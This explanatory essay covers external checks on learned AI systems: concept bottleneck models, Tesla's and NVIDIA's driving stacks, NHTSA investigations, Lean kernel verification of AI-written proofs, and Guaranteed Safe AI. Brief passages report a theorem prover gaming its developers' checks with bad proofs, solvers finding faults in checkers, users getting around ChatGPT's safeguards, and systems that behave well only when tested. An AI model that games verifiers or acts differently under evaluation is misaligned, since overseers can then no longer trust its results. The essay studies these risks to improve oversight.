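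### When the network learns the rules too

A concept bottleneck model learns its rules instead of having them fixed in advance. One network predicts human-named concepts, and a second part, usually a weighted sum, learns to predict the answer from them. People can inspect the weights and correct a concept by hand. Developers often train these models with concept labels, which removes much of the ambiguity described above but leaves another problem.

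The concept outputs are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose such a model controls how hard a car brakes. The network might output 0.99 for a nearby pedestrian and 0.80 for a distant one, and the second part might learn to brake harder for the higher number. Both outputs correctly indicate a pedestrian, so a test of the concepts would find no error, even though the "pedestrian" output also encodes distance. Researchers call this information leakage. It makes manual corrections unpredictable, because an engineer who changes 0.80 to 1 to confirm that a pedestrian is present would also make the car brake harder. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage, but the model then loses information it was using.

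Learning the rules also creates new shortcuts, in which the concepts and the rules are wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data include every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for the missing combination it gives −1, which is not a valid answer. When the rules are learned, these shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels do not reliably remove them, since a model can learn the right concepts and still combine them wrongly.

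### Concepts from large pretrained models

A developer could take concepts from a large vision model trained on millions of captioned photographs instead of learning them from stop decisions. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that such training removes some shortcuts. A model that matches pictures to captions has to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights, because captions mention them separately. The captions in effect supply rough concept labels and many tasks at once.

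Studies from 2025 found that vision-language models sometimes failed to identify basic visual concepts. In other experiments, language models had to invent both the concepts and a program to solve a task, and they reached high accuracy with concepts that did not match their names. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but nobody has shown that they make none.

Pretraining changes which solution a network is likely to find, but not which solutions the rule permits. If the developer keeps training the vision model on stop decisions alone, all 27 networks still achieve a perfect score, and nothing in the loss stops the pretrained meaning of "pedestrian" from changing. Freezing the vision model prevents that change but also keeps the model's errors. Larger models will therefore probably make shortcuts rarer, with little help from the rule layer. The rule layer still gives engineers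 control over the decision. They can change "stop for red lights or pedestrians" to "stop only for pedestrians" by editing one line, which is safe to the extent that the concepts are right.

### Is this safer than deep learning?

Some people who work on AI safety say that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than ordinary deep learning. Calling an output "pedestrian" does not make it detect pedestrians, and the hardest part of the system is still a neural network that nobody can read. The readable rules might even do harm by giving people confidence in a false explanation. Formal proofs have the same problem. A proof that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" output is on does not help when that output stays off in front of a pedestrian.

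The dashcam results support the doubters, since even the best concept score was very low. But the doubters overlook that separating the rules from the learned concepts makes errors easier to find. Suppose the ambulance drives towards a pedestrian, and its log records "red light: yes, pedestrian: no". Anyone who compares the log with the camera image can see that the software applied the rule correctly and the concept extractor was wrong. An engineer can then retrain or replace the extractor and keep the rule. A single network that goes straight from pixels to braking produces no intermediate statement to compare with the image.

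The engineer can test a concept before an accident happens, and testing it takes far fewer labels than teaching it. If the extractor misses one pedestrian in ten, the chance that it correctly reports all the pedestrians in 100 randomly chosen test images is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The test images have to include the combinations that matter, such as a pedestrian with no traffic light in view, and people have to label them by hand. Someone also has to think of running the test while the car is still making every decision correctly.

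## Self-driving cars: hand-written rules removed, or kept as a check

Carmakers have to decide whether to write rules such as "stop for a red light" into a car's software. In earlier self-driving systems, learned networks found lanes, traffic lights and other road users in the sensor data, and hand-written code then planned a path that followed the rules of the road. An end-to-end system uses one network for the whole task, from camera images to steering and braking. Tesla has moved to such a network and dropped most of its hand-written driving code. NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, also has an end-to-end network but runs a conventional system beside it.

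### Tesla's end-to-end network

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake, change lanes and cross junctions, but the driver has to keep watching and stays responsible. The release notes for version 12, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips and "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". The same change reached highway driving at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

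InsideEVs describes a demonstration in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that version 11 of Tesla's driving software had explicit code for roundabouts and version 12 had none. The car still waited at a roundabout for two approaching cars, which the network had learned to do from examples. At a stop sign, it slowed down but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. A network that imitates people will also learn to roll through them unless its developers deliberately train it on the rare full stops.

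Hand-written code does not guarantee that a car will come to a full stop at a stop sign either. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because an earlier version of FSD had a setting that let them roll slowly through some stop signs. But programmers had written that behaviour on purpose and could switch it off with an update. To remove a learned behaviour, they have to change the training and test whether the behaviour has gone.

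### Where the system departs from European rules

Tesla sets out its case against rules most fully in Tesla's *Article 39* filing for European approval. Article 39 lets regulators approve technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. The requirements here come from UN Regulation 171, which limits what a driver-assistance system may do. Tesla argues that its network chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which does not fit deterministic rules, and that many of the regulation's limits would prevent safe, intuitive actions. It asks for five exemptions:

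- On highways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided the car can visually monitor the driver.
- The same applies on all other roads.
- FSD may start a manoeuvre even when it has detected that the driver is distracted.
- It may corner with more sideways acceleration than the regulation allows.
- It may sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected, to match the surrounding traffic.

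The network's design explains only part of this list. A network that optimizes probabilities can still pass its output through a fixed speed limiter, as Tesla's does. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport regulator, explains that FSD cannot exceed 120 km/h on Finnish motorways. On other roads, drivers could let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, which allowed 120 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. Tesla told regulators that drivers needed this flexibility when the system misread a limit, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic.

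In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's request to cut the allowance to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The maximum in an 80 km/h zone is now 88 km/h. This fixed number gives the network less freedom over speed, but it applies to the limit the car has detected. If the car reads an 80 sign as 100, the allowance permits 110. This matters in practice because a Belgian safety group reported in September 2026 that FSD often misreads speed limits, according to *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026).

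RDW had granted provisional approval in April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 of its own test runs and a review of Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. It concludes that FSD is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver. Traficom likewise calls the driver's supervision the main means of managing risk, so the external check in Tesla's design is mostly the driver.

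Traficom does not dispute that FSD can improve safety, and notes that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. Its doubts are about sudden mistakes. A driver with both hands off the wheel first has to grasp it, possibly while it is turning, and FSD can act faster than people react, so the driver may need to anticipate the error. Finland still approved the system in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). EU countries may vote on it on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

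### NVIDIA's conventional stack

NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software as two "stacks", each a complete set of programs for driving. One is end-to-end and runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in images and language and outputs driving actions. The other is a conventional, safety-certified stack with separate perception and planning. NVIDIA first put the software into the new Mercedes-Benz CLA.

At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, outlined how the car chooses between Alpamayo and the conventional stack. A component he called a policy and safety evaluator lets Alpamayo drive when it has high confidence that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely, and otherwise hands control to the conventional stack. NVIDIA's product description does not list the conventional stack's rules, explain how the evaluator measures confidence, or give a figure for how often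 control switches between the two systems. Without that figure, people outside the company can't tell whether the conventional stack regularly prevents crashes or hardly ever acts.

Like other external checks, the conventional stack can stay in place when NVIDIA replaces Alpamayo with a larger model. The evaluator may be the weak point. If it relies on the learned driver's confidence, it will miss mistakes made with high confidence. For example, the Go program KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% shortly before it lost its loop of stones. An evaluator that compares the planned path with an explicit rule avoids this problem, as long as someone can write the rule.

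### A minimum following distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has published such a rule. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a small set of formulas for checking a planned manoeuvre, whatever software planned it. One of them gives the minimum distance to the car ahead. It assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind first keeps accelerating for a short response time and then brakes moderately:

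d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

The car behind travels at speed v and the car ahead at speed w. The response time is ρ, and a is the acceleration of the car behind during that time. The car behind then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most c. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

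Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, and the car behind could be accelerating at 3 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s², and the car ahead at 8 m/s². The distance is

d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as the rule requires when the gap gets too small, cannot hit the car ahead if the assumptions hold. People have to choose those assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

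| Assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 83 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 111 m |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| Car ahead brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 27 m |

At 108 km/h, 83 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, and other drivers will often move into it. A manufacturer that wants its cars to keep up with dense traffic therefore has a reason to choose more optimistic numbers, and it could still say that its cars obey RSS.

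The formula also needs an accurate distance. If the perception system measures a 70-metre gap as 90 metres, the check passes even though the car is closer than the required 83 metres. In the worst case the rule covers, the car would then hit the one in front at about 10 metres per second, or 37 km/h. The rule's cautious assumptions leave some room for error, since braking at 4.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 4 would avoid the crash. An engineer could also subtract 20 metres from every measured gap, but the car would then have to keep a measured gap of at least 103 metres.

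A hand-written check can't account for a car that the perception system has missed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in glare, dust and other conditions that impair cameras. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's records, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so a formula for safe following distance would have had neither a gap nor a speed to work with.

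Tesla had built a separate monitor to detect when the cameras were impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning until immediately before the impact, if at all. According to Tesla's analysis, a newer version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. A check that uses radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would be less likely to fail at the same time as the cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and FSD now uses only cameras to see the road.

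### Needless braking and the value of a check

A check can also stop the car from doing something safe. A rule against crossing a double line, for example, would leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry. This is the strongest part of Tesla's argument, and it becomes more persuasive as learned driving systems improve.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the check catches 90% of the learned driver's dangerous mistakes and that every mistake it misses causes a crash. The check also brakes needlessly once every 500 miles, and one in a thousand of those stops causes a rear-end collision. The check therefore causes two collisions per million miles, however good the learned driver is.

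| Learned driver's dangerous mistakes | Crashes prevented per million miles | Crashes caused per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 miles | 90 | 2 |
| One in 100,000 miles | 9 | 2 |
| One in a million miles | 0.9 | 2 |

The same check is very valuable with the weakest driver but harmful with the best. To stay useful as drivers improve, it has to become more accurate too, or step in only when a crash is close. Developers can estimate the real numbers by recording when a check would have intervened, without letting it control the car. Neither NVIDIA's product description nor Tesla's summary of its evidence includes such figures.

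### The US investigation of traffic violations

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether FSD breaks traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million Teslas and is based on 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports involve cars that drove through a red light or into an oncoming lane. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

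In some cases the car stopped at the red light and then drove on before it changed. The network may have detected the red light and driven on anyway, in which case a hand-written rule would have held the car back. Or it may have misclassified the light as green, in which case the rule would have let the car go, just as a stop rule fails when the network does not report a pedestrian. Some drivers complained that the screen had shown the wrong colour, which suggests that the network misclassified the light in at least some incidents.

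NHTSA has asked Tesla for the data that would settle this. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, requires a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system classified each signal, whether the classification was correct, and what the car then planned to do. In an end-to-end network, however, the signal shown on the screen is not necessarily what determined the braking.

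The widely repeated figure of at least 80 violations comes from the same letter. NHTSA lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports that "may relate to the alleged defect". Some of these 80 reports may describe the same event, and NHTSA has not confirmed each one as a violation. The increase from 58 to 80 in two months is also hard to interpret, because news of an investigation prompts more drivers to complain.

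The latest public step in this investigation appears to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It extended the deadline for two of Tesla's answers to 13 April 2026, including the one on design changes that may relate to the violations. NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis, as it did with the visibility investigation in March 2026.

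### Reports without miles

These reports do not show how often violations occurred per mile before or after the change, so critics of end-to-end driving cannot use them to show that deleting 300,000 lines of rules made violations more common. For example, if the old software drove 100 million miles and produced 10 reports, and the new software drove a billion miles and produced 50, the number of reports would have risen fivefold while the rate fell by half.

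Tesla's filing reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in 2025. If all 80 reports came from that year, that would be one per 25 million miles. The true rate of violations must be far higher, since few drivers write to a regulator when their car runs a red light without causing a crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off, which would provide some of the missing data.

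Even accurate rates would not isolate the effect of the rules. NHTSA's investigation covers both FSD (Supervised) and the earlier FSD (Beta). Tesla used the Beta name before and after it introduced the network, so some reports may concern hand-written code. Tesla also changed the training data and the car's computer over the same period, and drivers may have become less attentive as the software improved. A fair test would randomly assign cars to run the same software with or without a rule, then count violations from their logs.

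Tesla's safety claims have a similar problem. It reports that cars using FSD have 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and that drivers choose when to switch the system on. If they take over in heavy rain, those harder miles count as manual driving. The comparison also measures FSD together with an attentive driver, and does not test whether hand-written rules would have improved FSD.

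The European results have their own limits. Tesla reports no collisions caused by FSD in 793,000 miles of testing by its engineers, but by a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as one per 264,000 miles. In Tesla's tests on fixed routes, FSD passed 99.2% of the intersections and failed about one in 125, though Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. RDW reports that nearly 40,000 cars had driven 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents", but does not define the term. The European results also don't show whether the American complaints are justified, since RDW says that the US and European versions are not comparable.

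### Waymo's crash rate and the school buses

The evidence on Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, is better. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) measured its cars against human drivers in the same cities. Per mile driven, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The researchers work for Waymo, but the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and it reports crashes per mile, which can't be calculated from the complaints about Tesla.

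This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but poor evidence that built-in rules make cars safer, because Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in many other ways. They have lidar and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps, and drive only in areas that Waymo has prepared. Nobody has published a comparison of the same cars with and without an explicit safety check.

A low crash rate also does not mean that a car follows the rules. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025, Waymo recalled its software that December, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry a few months later. Passing a stopped bus rarely causes a crash, so these violations hardly affect the crash rate, but they put children at serious risk.

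Tesla's driverless taxis now face a similar complaint. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition covering about 1,000 cars and supported by three links to video footage. As of mid-October, NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation. School-zone speed limits may be the easiest of the disputed rules to enforce from outside the network. Where a zone has fixed hours, a program can enforce the limit using only a map, a clock and the car's speed, without recognizing anything in the camera image.

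## Machine-checked mathematics: the solver becomes general, the checker stays

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof because the proof is text, whereas a hand-written check on a car depends on the distances and traffic lights that the car's sensors report. In 2024 the strongest AI systems for olympiad geometry had geometric rules built into the part that searched for proofs. By 2026 general-purpose models did the searching, but developers still used a separate program to check the results.

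### From a geometry engine to general models

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, paired a language model with a hand-built deduction engine. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine applies its rules of geometry to the diagram until it finds nothing new. If it still has no proof, the language model suggests an addition, such as the midpoint D of the side BC. The engine now has two triangles, ABD and ACD, with three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, but its engine worked only for geometry.

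DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that can express proofs from any branch of mathematics. It attempted millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and training reinforced the proofs that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

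In July 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without a geometry engine or Lean. But human experts had to read each proof to grade it, and checking research mathematics this way is slow.

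General models have since learned to write very long proofs in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of its Claude model produced the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, and Claude translated a simplified version of his argument into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Claude is a general-purpose model, and a researcher only occasionally told it what to do next. By comparison, Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work.

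In October 2026 the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

AI systems have also found new theorems and had Lean check them. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It concerns two quantities that a computer can calculate from a square table of numbers. If the table has the rows a, b and c, d, then

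determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

The determinant of an n-by-n table can be computed using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The theorem shows that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power. Anthropic's bound, as given in Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, amounts to at least n^(c(log n)^(1/3)) operations for some constant c. The exponent grows with n, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power, even n¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3.

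### How a small kernel checks a long proof

A person or AI writing a proof in Lean can use commands such as "simplify this" or "try every case". Lean's outer software expands these commands into elementary steps, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks those steps.

Suppose the library contains a theorem h, which states that if n is even, then n² is even. To prove that 36 is even, an author applies h to the number 6 and a proof that 6 is even. The kernel substitutes 6 for n, so that h requires a proof of "6 is even", and checks that the author supplied one. It then accepts "36 is even". If the author had instead supplied a proof that 8 is even, the kernel would have rejected the step, and therefore the whole proof.

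The steps ultimately rest on axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs need only three standard axioms, and a single command lists all the ones a proof uses. An author who leaves a gap has to mark it with the word "sorry", which appears in that list.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers began checking it immediately. That evening Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written checkers had also accepted the full proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. This did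 not require anyone to read all 17 million lines, which would have been impossible in that time.

### Why a stronger solver does not weaken the check

The kernel's rules determine which proofs are valid before any solver starts searching. If the kernel is correct and the axioms are consistent, no valid proof can end in a false statement. A stronger solver finds more valid proofs, but it cannot change which proofs are valid.

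The kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if one step is wrong, even if ten million others are correct. A penalty in the loss doesn't give this protection, because a physics-informed network's training checks the equation only at sampled points. Better training may therefore find a wrong solution more reliably.

Rejecting a proof also does little harm. A driving check that intervenes needlessly can cause a rear-end collision, but a mathematician whose proof Lean rejects just has to keep working on it.

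The guarantee depends on the checking software being correct, and a stronger solver is better at finding faults in that software. In 2025 a prover trained by DeepSeek produced bad proofs that passed its developers' checks. Rute (2025) argued in an online discussion that the developers had trusted Lean's outer software too much, and recommended relying on a small amount of heavily inspected code and having other programs recheck the proofs. Training can make this problem worse because it reinforces any proof that passes, even if the model has no notion of cheating.

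Lean's kernel has had faults too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a programming error let the kernel accept a false proof, and that Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report. An outdated version of an independent checker accepted the same proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) objects that Lean puts too much into its kernel, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel missed. The second point is fair, but it doesn't show that rechecking is useless, since the false proof needed two unrelated faults to get past both the kernel and the checker.

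Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes one such checker, con-leche, which has a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche is not entirely independent of that kernel. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain faults. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, therefore recommends running con-leche alongside a version in another programming language, because the same fault is very unlikely to occur in both. Con-leche takes only about 100 seconds to verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

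Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to. But AI models have become very good at finding such faults, so a checker's maintainers have to keep strengthening it as solvers improve.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot tell whether that statement means what its author intended.

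Subtraction shows how easily the two can differ. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so subtraction stops at zero, and 3 − 5 is 0. The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, because the left side is 1 when n is 0.

n = 5: (5 − 1) + 1 = 4 + 1 = 5
n = 0: (0 − 1) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

The statement is obvious in school algebra but false in Lean, because it fails at n = 0. This mistake is fairly harmless, since the kernel will reject any attempted proof, and the repeated failures should prompt someone to recheck the statement.

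A mistake in the other direction can do real damage. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its software never lets a customer overdraw an account, and a programmer writes the specification as

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

If both amounts are natural numbers, this holds for every withdrawal. Taking 500 from a balance of 100 gives 0, which satisfies the condition. Lean would accept a very short proof, but the bank still wouldn't know whether overdrafts were prevented. As with the network that labelled pedestrians as red lights, the system would follow the formal rule exactly, but the words in the rule wouldn't mean what people intended.

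Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A plausible-looking version of the theorem lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, including 0, but this version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Buzzard also examined the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. An expert can quickly spot a missing theorem, but a subtly wrong statement takes more work to find. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically checked many of the remaining statements, although he had no reason to expect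 them to fail.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. These findings are a good reason not to treat a Lean certificate as a check of the written proof, but a much weaker reason to doubt the theorem. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, any valid proof of that statement is enough. The general result also covers every possible text, so it gives little indication of how often an expert will misread a particular statement.

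The best protection is to fix the statement before the solver starts. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, takes a list of permitted axioms and a trusted file that states the theorem without its proof. It then checks that the solver's file proves exactly that theorem using only those axioms. Mathlib already contained statements of both Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, which the new proofs had to match.

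Newer subjects lack such a statement. To read the formal classification of finite simple groups, a person has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof exists. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. This argument works less well for a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete. Definitions are even harder to check in a proof about how an AI system behaves, because the statement also has to describe the system's surroundings.

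### Proofs that nobody has read

The 5,600 lines of definitions are about one in every 7,700 lines of Axiom's code. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true has to read only those definitions, and the kernel checks the rest. This is a large advantage for oversight, because the amount people must inspect depends on the complexity of the statement, not the length of the proof.

But mathematicians usually want more from a proof than certainty. When OpenAI released its results, Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, compared the paper to the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She could not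 make sense of it without an AI model, which pieced together claims scattered across the text. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no mathematician had checked Anthropic's 70-page paper when the company posted it, though it came with about 73,000 lines of Lean.

A formal proof can also help people understand mathematics they thought they knew. Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published classification. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Specialists had relied on that proof for decades, but it was wrong, although the theorem is true, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The formal proof takes a different route.

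Long proofs are also easier to explore than their length suggests. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a reader can study what one of them states without reading how Claude proved it. But someone has to organize and explain these theorems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Anthropic expects that formal proofs may be the only way to keep up with what AI produces, but it also thinks they should not replace explanations written for people.

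### Does this vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025) reports that Gary Marcus, who co-wrote one of the neurosymbolic papers discussed earlier, presents the dispute over symbolic AI as being settled in his favour. The article gives AlphaGeometry as a leading example of the neurosymbolic approach. Sutton replied that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

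Marcus can point out that the formal proofs of 2026 depend on Lean, a symbolic system that people designed. They also build on Mathlib, which has had more than 700 contributors. Claude also uses Lean while developing a proof, not just to check it at the end. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to find new results more easily when it writes Lean, because it can test its ideas on partial proofs.

But AlphaGeometry's built-in knowledge of how to reason about geometry, the part most like Marcus's proposal, stayed at the top of the field for only about eighteen months. The models that reached the gold-medal score in 2025 used no symbolic tools, and more than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code. These results contradict the claim that neural networks cannot reason without symbolic help. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind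 of mistake a proof checker catches.

So the evidence favours Sutton on how to find proofs and Marcus on how to check them. Their positions conflict less than either man suggests. AlphaGo Zero dropped human strategy but kept the rules of Go, because without them there was no way to determine who had won. Lean's kernel plays the same role in mathematics, since it contains the rules of logic but no strategies for finding proofs. Developers therefore have no reason to remove the kernel when solvers improve.

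## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about behaviour from an explicit world model

A proof that an AI system will not hurt anyone has to include a description of how the system's actions affect the people and things around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write down this description and use it to prove that a system is safe before they let it act. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity.

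Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system's safety, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Proponents compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

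### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The **world model** describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system gave a particular output. The **safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by requiring the chance of an injury to stay below one in a million. The **verifier** must show that the system, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model. If it can't, the output is not carried out, and a simpler backup system may take over.

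The AI system can remain a black box, so this is an external check, like those in earlier sections. The world model extends what the check can cover. Without one, an engineer could prove that a pump never runs above a certain speed, but not that the basement never floods.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers.

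| Part | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect, fully audited by experts | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 4: logical rules that use concepts learned by a neural network | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
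| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 6: automated tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

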